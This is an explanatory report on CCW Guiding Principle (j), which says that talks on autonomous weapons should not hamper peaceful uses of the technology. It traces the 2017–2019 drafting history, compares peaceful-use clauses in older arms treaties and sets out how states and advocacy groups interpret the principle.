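# Guiding Principle (j) on autonomous weapons and peaceful uses of technology: origin, meaning and use by states

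## What Guiding Principle (j) says and the forum that adopted it

Guiding Principle (j) is one of eleven short statements on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) that governments endorsed at a meeting in Geneva in November 2019. It begins with the words "Discussions and any potential policy measures taken within the context of the CCW" and goes on to state that these "should not hamper" either "progress in or access to peaceful uses of intelligent autonomous technologies". The CCW is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that limits particular weapons. LAWS are, broadly, weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, though states have long disputed the definition.

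The principle means that when governments discuss such weapons under this treaty, or agree on rules for them, they should not slow the peaceful use of similar technology or block anyone's access to it. This is a concern because much of the technology is dual-use, meaning it serves both civilian and military purposes. For example, software that lets a drone recognise a truck can be used in a traffic survey or by an artillery unit.

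### The Convention, the Group and the consensus rule

The CCW aims to ban or restrict weapons that cause unjustifiable suffering to combatants or harm civilians indiscriminately, according to *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* by UNODA, the United Nations' disarmament office. The treaty itself holds only general provisions, and its five protocols set the actual limits. They cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. States choose which protocols to join. In July 2023 the Convention had 126 parties, but the protocol on explosive remnants had only 97. Any party may propose a further protocol, which is the obvious route to binding CCW rules on autonomous weapons. The parties set a precedent for acting early in 1995, when they banned blinding lasers before anyone had used them.

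The member states are formally called High Contracting Parties. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that they numbered 128 by November 2026. By then, they had still not agreed on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

Talks on the subject began informally in 2014 and moved in 2017 to a Group of Governmental Experts (the Group, or GGE). Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, explain that states deliberately gave the Group a broad, exploratory mandate because they still held very different views of the problem after three years of informal talks. Despite the word "experts", the Group is a body of governments, and every party is a member. UNODA lists other states, international organisations, academics and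 civil society among those who may attend. The Group can only make recommendations to the High Contracting Parties, which take the decisions.

Both bodies work by consensus, so a text passes only if no participating state objects, and a single state can force changes to its wording. In 2019 most states spoke of "human control" over weapons, but the United States insisted on removing that phrase as a stand-alone term from the Group's final report, and according to Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin it was removed. Seven years later Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report of a CCW review conference. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, states instead accepted a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with no settled legal status. Principle (j) is on the list because no state blocked it, which is weak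 evidence of how many states wanted it.

The Group first affirmed ten "possible" principles in 2018, including the peaceful-uses sentence as item (i). In 2019 it dropped the word "possible" and inserted a new item (c), which made the peaceful-uses sentence item (j). The High Contracting Parties endorsed all eleven principles at their meeting of 13–15 November 2019, and the list is Annex III of the United Nations' *Final report* (2019). They adopted that report by consensus after considerable debate, according to the Arms Control Association.

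The other ten principles are mostly about weapons. Under them, international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies fully to autonomous weapons, and humans remain responsible for decisions on their use, within an accountable chain of command. States must check that new weapons are legal. They should also assess risks, consider the dangers of hacking, proliferation and acquisition by terrorists, and arrange human–machine interaction so that the weapons are used lawfully. They should avoid describing the technology in human terms and consider how it might help to uphold the law. States can treat the CCW as an appropriate framework for the whole subject.

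### The sentence, phrase by phrase

The oddest word in Guiding Principle (j) is the first, "Discussions". Regulation can obstruct research, but it is hard to see how a week of diplomatic talks could. Richard Moyes makes this point in *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019), a policy note from Article 36, a British non-profit that scrutinises weapons, and calls the implied anxiety "wildly out of step with reality". Talks might still affect the reputation of a technology, and therefore investment in it. Delegations raised a roughly similar worry in 2018, but the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) lists the possible loss of confidence in civilian technology among the risks of the weapons themselves, and nobody in the report attributes it to the meetings.

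Because the sentence includes "discussions", a delegation can invoke it against an idea at any stage, long before there is a draft rule whose effects anyone could check. The Group also applied the point to its own conduct. The United Nations' *Chair’s summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019), which the chair issued on his own responsibility, includes a remark on the importance of the Group not hindering civilian development and applications.

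The phrase "any potential policy measures" is not limited to treaties, so even a voluntary code of conduct would have to meet the same standard. In 2018 delegations were considering a binding instrument, a political declaration, and practical work on applying existing law, such as sharing best practices for weapons reviews, all of which would count as policy measures on an ordinary reading. Others thought that no further legal measures were needed.

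The words "within the context of the CCW" then limit the principle's scope. It would not cover a treaty that states negotiated elsewhere. Such a treaty was a real possibility in 2019, when some delegations wanted binding rules that could take the form of a standalone treaty, according to the United Nations summary. The principle also does not cover export controls or AI laws that a government adopts for its own reasons. The text leaves open whether it covers a national law passed to carry out a future CCW protocol, because that law would be a national measure that originated in the CCW.

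"Should" is weaker than the "shall" of treaty drafting and the "must" that the drafters used in the same list for human responsibility, accountability and the legal review of new weapons. They used "should" for human–machine interaction, security risks, risk assessment and peaceful uses. The stronger word suits accountability and legal review because both refer back to law that already binds states, while no existing rule of the CCW obliges anyone to promote civilian robotics.

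Principle (j) sets no threshold for "hamper". The drafters did not write "unduly hamper" or ask states to weigh the burden on civilian technology against the humanitarian gain. Read literally, a trivial paperwork requirement for a drone exporter would conflict with the principle, as would a ban on the drone. A sensible reader would apply some test of proportion, but the text does not contain one.

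"Progress in" concerns whether laboratories and companies keep developing the technology, while "access to" concerns who gets it. A rule could leave research in rich countries untouched and still make it harder for a poorer country to buy the results. Moyes of Article 36 finds it implausible that states would ban sensors, computers and algorithms by accident, but allows that the fear about access "may be a more reasonable concern", because officials might label certain technologies dual-use and then make politicised decisions about where they may go. On access, principle (j) is also in some tension with principle (f), under which states acquiring autonomous weapons should consider the risk of proliferation, because transfer controls are a standard answer to proliferation and would restrict access.

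Grammatically, principle (j) refers to access to peaceful uses of the technologies, not to the technologies themselves. The French version in the United Nations' *Rapport final* (2019), a translation from the English, makes this explicit by ending with "l'accès à ces utilisations" (access to these uses). On this reading, a state could not use principle (j) to claim a particular chip or guidance sensor, but could complain that it had lost a peaceful application. In practice, access to the uses often depends on access to the hardware. The principles also do not define "peaceful", and states have since argued over this gap.

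The last phrase, "intelligent autonomous technologies", appears nowhere else in the list. The opening paragraph and five of the other principles use a different term, "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems". Article 36 asks whether one of these is a subset of the other or whether they cover the same technologies, and finds no explanation. The most likely reason for the change is that a sentence about civilian benefits would read strangely if it referred to peaceful uses of weapons technology. It is unclear whether a system that follows fixed rules and learns nothing is "intelligent", or whether a component such as a camera is an autonomous technology. The drafters also had no agreed idea of autonomy to rely on. The Group's 2018 report describes autonomy as a spectrum and notes that people's understanding of it changes as the technology advances.

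### What legal weight it has

Principle (j) is not legally binding, and no state signed or ratified it. In the list's opening paragraph, the Group affirms the principles "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", which leaves states free to write a later instrument with a stronger peaceful-uses clause, a weaker one, or none.

Principle (j) is meant to guide further work. UNODA describes all eleven principles this way, and Article 36 points to the phrase "potential policy measures" as a sign that the principles are not themselves such measures. The 2019 decision that endorsed the principles also left them open to change, since the Group was to consider them and "may further develop and elaborate" them. The English wording comes from a draft quoted by PAX (2019), a Dutch peace organisation, and the French text of the final decision also permits this.

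During the 2019 talks, a number of delegations called for a political declaration of non-binding commitments, possibly based on the eleven guiding principles, which suggests that they did not see the principles as one already. France and Germany then presented the same principles as a political declaration through the Alliance for Multilateralism, a diplomatic initiative. The wording did not change, and the principles remained non-binding, because a political declaration does not bind states.

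The sentence does have the authority of consensus. No party that took part in the 2019 meeting blocked it, so a diplomat can quote it as something the other delegations accepted. That is useful in a forum where one objection can stop a text.

### Peaceful-use clauses in older treaties

Three older arms treaties also protect peaceful uses of a dangerous technology, and they go much further. The best known clause is Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The text on UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* page gives parties an "inalienable right" to develop research, production and use of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes if they respect the treaty's bans on spreading and acquiring nuclear weapons. Parties also undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, and those able to help others must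 do so, with due consideration for the developing parts of the world. The verb "hamper" appears in Article III(3) rather than Article IV. It requires parties to carry out safeguards (the inspections that check for diversion to weapons) in a way that avoids hampering economic or technological development.

The peaceful-use clause of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 itself uses the verb "hamper". Under Article X, which UNODA's *International Cooperation and Assistance* quotes, parties implement the treaty in a way "designed to avoid hampering" their economic or technological development. They also commit to cooperate in biology for the prevention of disease and other peaceful purposes. Measures to support these commitments include national reports, a database and a sponsorship programme that a review conference set up in 2011.

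The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has the most detailed clause, *Article XI Economic and Technological Development*. It too begins with a duty to avoid hampering development. It then gives states the right to research, produce, acquire, transfer and use chemicals, subject to the rest of the Convention. States may not keep trade restrictions among themselves that are incompatible with their obligations and impede peaceful chemistry, and they must review their national trade rules to bring them into line with the Convention. The treaty's organisation, the OPCW, calls upholding the ban while promoting peaceful exchange "a very delicate balancing-act".

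Principle (j), by contrast, gives no state a right to the technology and no state a duty to share it. It also contains nothing comparable to Article XI for a government that objects to another's export controls. It says only that peaceful uses should not be hindered. A developing country seeking help with civilian AI could cite Article IV or Article X as models for what it wants, but it could not use principle (j) to claim that help.

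Principle (j) does, however, reach further than the treaty clauses in one respect. Those clauses concern how parties carry out prohibitions in the same treaties. A state's nuclear power programme is protected because the state has accepted the ban on weapons and, in most cases, inspections. Principle (j) came before any CCW prohibition on autonomous weapons, and it applies to the talks about whether to have one. So far, states can invoke its protection for peaceful uses without having given up anything in return.

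The shared verb alone does not establish that the Geneva drafters copied the older treaties. "Should not hamper" is ordinary diplomatic English, and the Group's 2018 report uses it again in an unrelated passage, where some delegations held that the lack of an agreed definition of the weapons "should not hamper discussions or progress within the CCW".

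## How the wording was negotiated from 2017 to 2019

Governments agreed on the substance of principle (j) in November 2017 and on its exact wording at a session that ended on 1 September 2018. In 2019 they changed its letter but not its wording. No single author can be named, but observers in the room recorded the positions a few delegations took on the text.

The drafting history of the sentence begins with the Group's first report, which delegates negotiated within two days in November 2017. The concern behind it may be older, since states had been discussing autonomous weapons informally since 2014.

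### The first report, November 2017

The Group almost failed to meet that year because some parties had not paid their dues. Brazil owed the vast majority of the money and had paid nothing since 2010, according to *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2018), written for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban. Brazil then paid what it owed, and delegates from 86 countries took part in the session of 13–17 November. Amandeep Singh Gill, an Indian ambassador, chaired it.

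Much of what is known about individual interventions comes from Ray Acheson's bulletins from the talks, written for Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. Acheson openly favoured a ban, but the bulletins often record which countries asked for what.

Two states raised peaceful uses on the first day, and both wanted to prohibit the weapons. *Confronting reality* (Acheson, 2017) reports that Iraq called for practical steps towards a ban but urged that it must not hamper peaceful uses of aspects of the technology. This wording is very close to the eventual principle, which also uses the verb "hamper", but it is Acheson's paraphrase, and the Iraqi delegate may have used other words.

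Cuba asked a panel of six experts from universities and industry whether a ban would necessarily interfere with peaceful uses of artificial intelligence or other autonomous technologies. The panellists seemed to agree that it would not. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compared it with the British ban on automatic weapons, which does not stop anyone using metal for other things. The comparison works for a rule against a finished weapon, but less well for a rule on components or software.

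Chile argued that dual-use technology was no obstacle to a prohibition, because almost all military technology has civilian uses. Japan found it hard to draw the line between civilian and military uses of autonomy. Later in the week, Poland asked states to address dual use together with proliferation, a concern that tends to lead to controls on technology rather than guarantees of access. Acheson does not record any of the three asking for a clause on peaceful uses.

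Gill's first draft of the report, put forward on Thursday 16 November, included a reference to peaceful uses. France asked him to delete the reference because the point went without saying, but Brazil wanted to keep it. Acheson's *In pursuit of the unizonk* (2017) reports no further explanation from either delegation and no comment on the phrase from any other state.

France objected to redundancy, and nothing in its objection suggests that it thought rules on weapons should be allowed to obstruct civilian robotics. France did have other reasons to care about the text, since it and Germany were proposing a non-binding political declaration and considered a prohibition premature. Brazil, by contrast, had called for a ban for the first time that week and evidently saw no conflict between prohibiting the weapons and protecting the civilian technology.

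The draft also included a sentence stating that industry was driving the technology. Egypt, which had signed but not ratified the CCW, replied that militaries were driving it too and suggested deleting the sentence. According to Acheson's *These are the droids we're looking for* (2017), the claim was still in the second draft, but states that opposed it got it removed before adoption. Acheson suspected an attempt to hide the arms industry's role.

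The disputed sentence on industry would have strengthened the case for principle (j), because if civilian companies lead the field, they are the most likely to be affected by a badly drawn weapons rule. Without that sentence, the case for protecting civilian work rested on the more modest point that the technology has both civilian and military uses.

Gill issued a revised draft on Friday afternoon, and the Group adopted its report (CCW/GGE.1/2017/3) by consensus at about 7 p.m. According to *GGE on LAWS finalises report*, an article on the digital policy site Digital Watch, the Group concluded that its work should not hamper civilian research, development and use, because the technologies behind "intelligent autonomous systems" have a dual nature. The conclusion covered both slowing progress and restricting access.

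France therefore did not get the deletion it wanted. The idea Brazil had defended stayed in the text, but apparently not in Brazil's preferred wording, since the adopted conclusion protected "civilian" activity. It is unclear who proposed the change.

The High Contracting Parties, who make the treaty's decisions, met the following week. They noted the Group's report and "welcomed" its conclusions and recommendations, according to the United Nations record of the meeting. They therefore approved a version of the peaceful-uses sentence two years before they endorsed the guiding principles.

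### The principles of 2018

The parties also kept Gill as chair for 2018, when the Group met for a week in April and another in late August. By April he was using some of the vocabulary that ended up in principle (j). The United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018), which covers the April meeting, records that he asked a panel of experts which "emerging technologies in the area of intelligent autonomous systems" armed forces were most likely to apply.

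Gill circulated draft conclusions on the evening of Wednesday 29 August (Acheson, 2018, *New law needed now*). Delegations spent Thursday on them, and some proposed so many changes that they "essentially rewrote the document" (Acheson, 2018, *Effectuating our intention*). Acheson also complained that the chair had introduced new terms "at the eleventh hour", including "intelligent autonomous systems", when the Group's mandate was to discuss autonomous weapon systems.

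The term was not new, since Gill had used it in April and it appears in Digital Watch's summary of the 2017 report. But the complaint is useful evidence about who wrote the wording, because an observer who had followed the talks for years associated this vocabulary with the chair and not with any delegation. In the final principle, "systems" became "technologies".

Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists further drafts dated 30 and 31 August and a final text dated 1 September. According to the foundation ICT4Peace (2018), delegates worked eight extra hours on the last day and finished at 1:10 a.m. on Saturday.

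Few states seem to have expected to negotiate principles. *Mind the downward spiral* (Acheson, 2018) describes confusion on the Friday as states began to realise that they were supposed to agree on text with implications for later work. Acheson warned that governments can use such documents to limit discussions, so the wording was worth contesting even that late.

The disputes Acheson describes were about other issues. The United States and Russia argued that international human rights law does not necessarily apply to autonomous weapons, while Austria and Costa Rica insisted on references to ethics and human rights. Austria and Costa Rica partly succeeded, as the opening paragraph of the 2018 principles mentions "relevant ethical perspectives" but not human rights law. Article 36 criticised this omission when the parties endorsed the list a year later.

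States also disagreed over whether the text should mention possible benefits of autonomous weapons. The United States thought these weapons could help armed forces comply with the law, and Australia wanted the text to say more about benefits. Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, Cuba, Ecuador and Mexico repeatedly refused. The surviving principle on this point is only a request that states consider using the technology to uphold compliance with the law.

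A delegation could reject the benefits of autonomous weapons and still defend the benefits of civilian technology, as Brazil did. In 2017 it had asked to keep "peaceful uses". Brazil, Austria and Chile also proposed a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument, but Australia, Israel, South Korea, Russia and the United States blocked anything beyond further discussion.

Acheson does not mention peaceful uses among the disputes of that night. A likely reason is that the Group had already adopted a similar sentence nine months earlier, so nobody needed to reargue the point. The omission is only weak evidence that all delegations were content, because a short campaign article would naturally focus on the disputes its author cared about most.

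By the end, the Group had affirmed ten "possible guiding principles", and the peaceful-uses sentence was item (i). Two days later, the UN Secretary-General welcomed the consensus in a press release (United Nations, *Secretary-General welcomes consensus on possible guiding principles*, 2018).

### How much support the chair reported

Gill also summarized the year's discussions, on his own responsibility, in an annex to the United Nations report of the 2018 session. He discussed peaceful uses twice and described the level of support differently each time.

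Gill wrote in paragraph 41, on humanitarian challenges, that "many delegations" insisted that regulation must leave civilians free to develop related technologies and put them to good use. He did not name or count these delegations. In paragraph 54, at the end of the summary, he wrote that "delegations agreed" that future policy measures should not impede progress in or access to peaceful uses.

The two statements are compatible if the first refers to the delegations that made the point aloud and the second to what the whole Group accepted when it adopted the principles. Paragraph 41, though vague, is the better measure of active support, because paragraph 54 shows little beyond the fact of consensus.

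According to paragraph 54, delegations called the principles an "early harvest" that they could update as work progressed, and thought the list could also help people who make policy on intelligent autonomous systems outside the CCW. The peaceful-uses sentence is limited to measures taken within the CCW, so it would have been less directly useful to those policymakers than, for example, the principle on human responsibility.

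### A new letter in 2019

The last night of talks was even longer in 2019 than in 2018. Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures* reports that work continued until 3 a.m. and that Russia and the United States objected to references to human control.

The Group added a new principle (c), on interaction between humans and machines, which moved the old items (c) to (j) down one letter each. This can confuse readers of the older documents. In the 2018 list, (j) is the statement that the CCW offers an appropriate framework for the subject.

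The peaceful-uses sentence is identical in the 2018 list and the list that the High Contracting Parties endorsed in November 2019. The unchanged text does not show whether anyone tried to amend the sentence in 2019, but any attempt must have failed.

### The versions compared

The table lists the successive versions, with the two passages from Gill's summary for comparison. The exact wording of the 2017 entries is less certain because it comes from observers' reports of the text.

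| Version | What should not get in the way | What should remain unobstructed |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, 16 November 2017, as Acheson describes it | Unclear | A right to "peaceful uses" |
| Adopted report, 17 November 2017, as Digital Watch summarises it | The Group's work | Progress in, or access to, civilian research and development and use of the technologies |
| Principle (i), 2018 | "Discussions and any potential policy measures taken within the context of the CCW" | "progress in or access to peaceful uses of intelligent autonomous technologies" |
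| Chair's summary, 2018, paragraph 41 | "any possible regulation" | Development or application of related technologies in the civilian sector "for beneficial uses" |
| Chair's summary, 2018, paragraph 54 | "any future policy measures" | Progress in, or access to, peaceful uses of intelligent autonomous technologies |
| Principle (j), 2019 | As in 2018 | As in 2018 |

The comparison suggests that "Discussions", the odd first word of principle (j), is left over from the 2017 version, in which the Group made a promise about its own work. In 2018 the drafters extended that promise to "any potential policy measures". No account of the drafting confirms this origin, but it would explain why the principle covers diplomatic talks at all. Neither passage in Gill's summary mentions discussions.

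The first draft may have been stronger than any later version. Acheson says it referred to "retaining the right to" peaceful uses, which would have brought it closer to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. If that is exact, the reference to a right was gone by the time the Group adopted its report the next day. But Acheson may have been summarizing a milder sentence.

The move from "peaceful" to "civilian" and back changed the scope. "Civilian" depends on who is using the technology, and "peaceful" on what they are using it for. An army's mine-clearing robot is arguably peaceful but not civilian, whereas a private company's research on targeting software could pass as civilian without being peaceful. The 2017 version also named research and development, while in the 2018 version research can be covered only by the phrase "progress in".

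### Who pushed for the wording

The only specific requests on record about the phrase came from Brazil, which wanted to keep it, and France, which wanted to delete it. Gill was at least as important, because he put forward the drafts in both years. This does not make the sentence an Indian proposal, since as chair he had to produce a text that every delegation could accept, and he may have taken the idea from Iraq's statement three days earlier or from an unrecorded conversation.

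On the first day of the 2017 session, India's own delegation warned against jumping to consensus on definitions, or on regulations based on an incomplete understanding of the technology. This caution is compatible with wanting to protect civilian uses, but distinct from it.

Iraq and Cuba showed concern about peaceful uses but, as far as Acheson's bulletins show, did not propose text. The three states with a documented interest in the subject in 2017, Brazil, Cuba and Iraq, all supported a ban. France, which did not support a ban, wanted the reference removed. This counts against any theory that opponents of regulation inserted the sentence to obstruct a treaty, though three states are a small sample and opponents of a treaty had no need to speak up for a clause that was already in the chair's draft.

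There is less evidence about the other likely candidates. The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of more than 100 mostly developing states, called for a binding instrument and submitted papers on "general principles" to the Group in both 2017 and 2018. This makes it a plausible source of support, particularly on access to technology, but does not show that it proposed or defended this wording.

China asked for many changes to the first draft in 2017, including deleting a paragraph on international humanitarian law, but Acheson records no Chinese request about peaceful uses. Russia called the draft well balanced and advised against picking it apart, and Japan was comfortable with it. Both were therefore willing to accept the draft's reference to peaceful uses.

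In 2017, South Korea was recorded as saying that states needed to understand the subject better before acting. The United States commented on the humanitarian law paragraph and on the mandate. Its paper for the April 2018 meeting, "Humanitarian Benefits of Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems", concerns the military side of the technology. Some of these governments may have been among the "many delegations" that Gill heard defending civilian uses in 2018, but he did not name the delegations.

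## Three readings of the principle

Governments and campaigners have interpreted Principle (j) in three ways. The United States and Russia treat concern for civilian technology as a reason to limit regulation. A group of mostly developing states wants to turn the principle into a right of equal access to artificial intelligence. Human Rights Watch and Article 36 consider the principle obvious or unnecessary.

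### A limit on regulation

In 2020 the Group's chair, the Latvian ambassador Jānis Kārkliņš, invited states to explain in writing how they would put the guiding principles into practice. The United States replied with *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020), and its remarks on (j) begin, "Technology should not be stigmatized." They then list civilian benefits of autonomy, such as driverless cars, better medical diagnoses and safer surgery.

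The United States concluded that governments should not restrict research and development on the grounds that the results could be used in weapons. This is the most persuasive part of its case. Almost any advance in machine vision or route planning could be used in a weapon, so a rule based on possible military use would have no clear limit. It would also affect research at an early stage, when nobody knows what the main use will be.

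The United States then extended the argument from hospitals to the battlefield. It called for "close consideration" of how the same technologies could save lives in armed conflict, and cited principle (h), on using emerging technology to uphold the law. It concluded that the use of these technologies for "defensive or other beneficial purposes" should remain unhindered, and condemned only uses meant to violate international law. This reading distinguishes lawful uses from unlawful ones, whereas the wording of (j) distinguishes peaceful uses from all others.

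Canada also looked beyond civilian use, writing in an undated commentary on the principles that CCW discussions should not hamper research on autonomous systems in general, because the technologies have benefits "for civilian as well as military purposes". At the same time, it supported international efforts to ban fully autonomous weapons, which it believed could never comply with humanitarian law.

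Campaigners for a treaty could accept much of what the United States wrote about research. In its *Commentary for the Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2020), the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots proposed a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, which would focus on conduct "rather than specific technology". The Campaign wanted to stigmatize only the weapons that a treaty would ban. It disagreed with the United States mainly about military systems. The Campaign would prohibit the development of weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control, including some that rely on machine learning too complex for their users to understand. The United States rejected a ban on autonomous weapons and thought that some systems of this general kind could be lawful.

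Russia has made a related argument about definitions, without citing principle (j) by letter. In *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021), it opposed a binding instrument and any moratorium on the weapons or the technologies used to create them. It warned against "hasty decisions" that could hinder technological progress, and wanted states to ensure that research in peaceful robotics and AI was not compromised. By 2022 it was arguing that any definition of the weapons should meet this condition. Its 2024 submission to the United Nations repeated that a working definition should not be construed as limiting progress or undermining such research.

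A definition decides what a rule covers. If negotiators defined autonomous weapons only by what the software does, such as recognising objects and acting on the result, the definition could easily include a warehouse robot. Russia's 2024 paper avoids this by also requiring that a definition not rely on functions alone.

Russia's own definition, however, does little for civilian technology. It covers fully autonomous unmanned systems, other than ordnance, that carry out "combat and support missions" without any operator involvement. Taken literally, "support missions" could include an army's unarmed supply truck, which is far closer to a civilian vehicle than a weapon that selects targets is. Anand and Puscas (2023), in *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a comparison for the UN's disarmament research institute, report that Russia's 2022 version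 left out unmanned aerial vehicles and existing highly automated military systems. These exclusions mainly benefit armed forces and would do nothing for civilian research.

Japan put the concern more narrowly in a working paper for the United Nations. It argued that states should discuss weapon systems rather than specific technologies such as autonomy, because talks focused on a technology could have "chilling effects" on civilian innovation (Japan, 2024). This is probably the best available defence of the word "Discussions" in principle (j), but Japan gave no example of such an effect. Japan also did not treat the risk as a reason to have no rules. It wanted effective rules but did not insist that they be binding, and it argued that states must not permit lethal autonomous weapons that operate completely without human involvement.

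### Whether "peaceful" includes defence

The United States did not define "peaceful" or explicitly claim that it includes defensive military use. Its closing sentence may state policy more than it interprets the text. But the sentence appears in its commentary on (j), so a reader could reasonably take it to describe what the principle protects.

A broad meaning of "peaceful" has some support. The change from "civilian" to "peaceful" in 2018 made room for some work by armed forces. The older Biological Weapons Convention also allows biological agents for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", which counts protection against an attack as peaceful. The American phrase "defensive or other beneficial purposes" has a similar structure.

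However, "protective" in that treaty refers to things like vaccines and detectors, not to weapons used for defence, such as a gun that defends a base. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists peaceful purposes, protection against chemical weapons, and military purposes that do not involve chemical weapons as separate categories. Its drafters evidently did not think that every lawful military purpose was peaceful.

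The other guiding principles also support a narrower reading. Principle (h) already covers the possible benefits of weapons technology, and under it states need only give them "consideration". If (j) protected the same benefits, states would have agreed both to consider them and not to hamper them. In the 2018 negotiations, Brazil and other Latin American states refused to endorse the benefits of autonomous weapons, so they are unlikely to have agreed to protect them in a principle about peaceful uses.

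The American commentary on principle (a) offers a good test case, the active protection system, which detects incoming projectiles and shoots them down, often too quickly for a person to approve each shot. The United States considered that such a system could be lawful if it reliably engaged only projectiles. This may well be right, but the system also selects and attacks targets without further human action, which is roughly how the Group describes the weapons it discusses. If (j) covered defensive uses, it would protect some of the weapons that the CCW talks are about.

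The broad meaning would also be hard to limit, because most governments describe their armed forces as defensive. The narrower meaning fits the text better. It still allows military activities such as mine clearance and medical care to count as peaceful, and states can justify active protection systems under humanitarian law without calling them peaceful.

### A guarantee of equal access

In March 2022 ten CCW delegations submitted a "Roadmap towards New Protocol on Autonomous Weapons Systems". They were Argentina, Costa Rica, Guatemala, Kazakhstan, Nigeria, Panama, the Philippines, Sierra Leone, the State of Palestine and Uruguay. According to Anand and Puscas, the delegations wanted to expand principle (j) so that CCW discussions and policy measures would not hinder each party's right to AI technologies for peaceful purposes. Parties would be entitled to access, develop, research, produce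 and use the technologies "without discrimination".

This would turn principle (j) into a right that covers the technologies themselves as well as their peaceful uses. The Roadmap also names production, so a state could claim an interest in building AI systems as well as buying them. The new text is close to Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose right to peaceful nuclear energy also applies "without discrimination".

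The case for such a right is strongest for countries that import most of their advanced technology. If a CCW protocol led exporting governments to treat image-recognition systems as sensitive, a hospital in Sierra Leone could lose a diagnostic tool even though the country had never tried to build an autonomous weapon. A hospital in an exporting country would keep the same tool.

The complaint extends beyond autonomous weapons. The UN Secretary-General's report *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (June 2022) collects governments' views on the subject, including on undue restrictions on exports to developing countries. The Roadmap would bring a similar concern into the CCW.

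Article 36 harshly criticized the rest of principle (j) but took the worry about access more seriously. Moyes argued that any such risk would depend entirely on how states drafted an instrument, and thought this part of the principle could usefully guide them once they began writing rules. For example, drafters could state that a protocol does not justify restrictions on civilian transfers.

The Roadmap treated the principle as compatible with a treaty and recommended that the Group receive a mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument within the CCW. In July 2022, seven of its ten sponsors went further and joined Ecuador in submitting a full draft, called Protocol VI. Brazil, Cuba and Iraq had also supported a ban in 2017 while expressing concern for peaceful uses. For these states, a guarantee of access makes a treaty easier to accept, much as Article IV did for countries that gave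 up nuclear weapons.

Like the original principle, the expanded right would not apply to a government's own export controls. Russia argued in 2021 that states should discuss export-control obligations in the forums that already deal with them, which would leave these controls, the main obstacle to access, outside the principle's scope.

It is also unclear what would count as discrimination. The Roadmap includes the risks of proliferation and of terrorists acquiring the weapons, and an exporter that takes those risks seriously will not treat every buyer alike. The sponsors would probably accept a refusal based on evidence that the buyer planned to divert the technology. They would presumably want to rule out refusals based on political alignment, but exporters rarely admit to that motive.

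### A harmless or needless statement

France expressed an early version of this view in 2017, when it asked the chair to delete the reference to peaceful uses because it considered the point obvious. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch took a similar position in March 2019, when the sentence was still on the list of "possible" principles. Her *Statement on Guiding Principles, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems* included it among the "uncontroversial points" that the Group had already agreed on.

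Docherty considered the principles as a whole an inadequate response, though she did not object to protecting peaceful technology. She complained that the Group was restating agreed points instead of discussing the range of proposals for what to do next about the weapons. By her account, most states in the room had called for a binding instrument, but the principles did not indicate that one was even a possible goal.

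Her description of the point as uncontroversial was fair for civilian uses, since no delegation is on record as wanting to obstruct medical robots. The description became harder to sustain in September 2020, when the United States added defensive military uses to the same sentence.

Moyes was more suspicious in the Article 36 policy note of November 2019. He could not tell whether delegations that raised the fear of hampering progress had a genuine, "perhaps naïve", concern or were simply adding another obstacle. He had no doubt that states could draft rules on autonomous weapons without constraining other technology, and reported that representatives of the technology sector had expressed no concern about this.

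His main evidence was the CCW's own ban on blinding lasers, which he wrote had "clearly had no impact" on civilian technology. The protocol avoids such an impact by prohibiting only the use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye. Surgical lasers and barcode scanners fall outside the definition because nobody designs them for combat. Even military rangefinders remain lawful, and the protocol expressly excludes blinding that is an incidental effect of the legitimate military use of lasers.

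The comparison with blinding lasers is good evidence that a CCW ban need not affect civilian industry, but it is less conclusive about autonomy. A blinding laser has a distinctive and narrow purpose, so a rule can define the weapon by its intended effect. Autonomy is a way of controlling many different machines, and the software that guides an armed drone may be nearly identical to that in a delivery drone. Like Stuart Russell's comparison with the British ban on automatic weapons, the laser comparison applies best to rules on complete weapons.

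Moyes also objected that the sentence encouraged a defensive way of thinking. He wanted states to ask what social benefits they expected from new technologies, and to ask the same about military applications. This goes further than calling the principle needless, because he criticised it for leaving this question out. His proposal would also demand a lot of a treaty body whose mandate is limited to particular weapons.

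### Who took up the principle in 2020

Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists 28 commentaries responding to Kārkliņš's request. Individual governments submitted 24 of them, and the other four came from a group of states, the Non-Aligned Movement, the International Committee of the Red Cross and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. In the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's next yearly chapter on the Group, Laura Bruun (2021) counts only 23 commentaries and working papers, from 26 states, the Non-Aligned Movement and civil society organisations.

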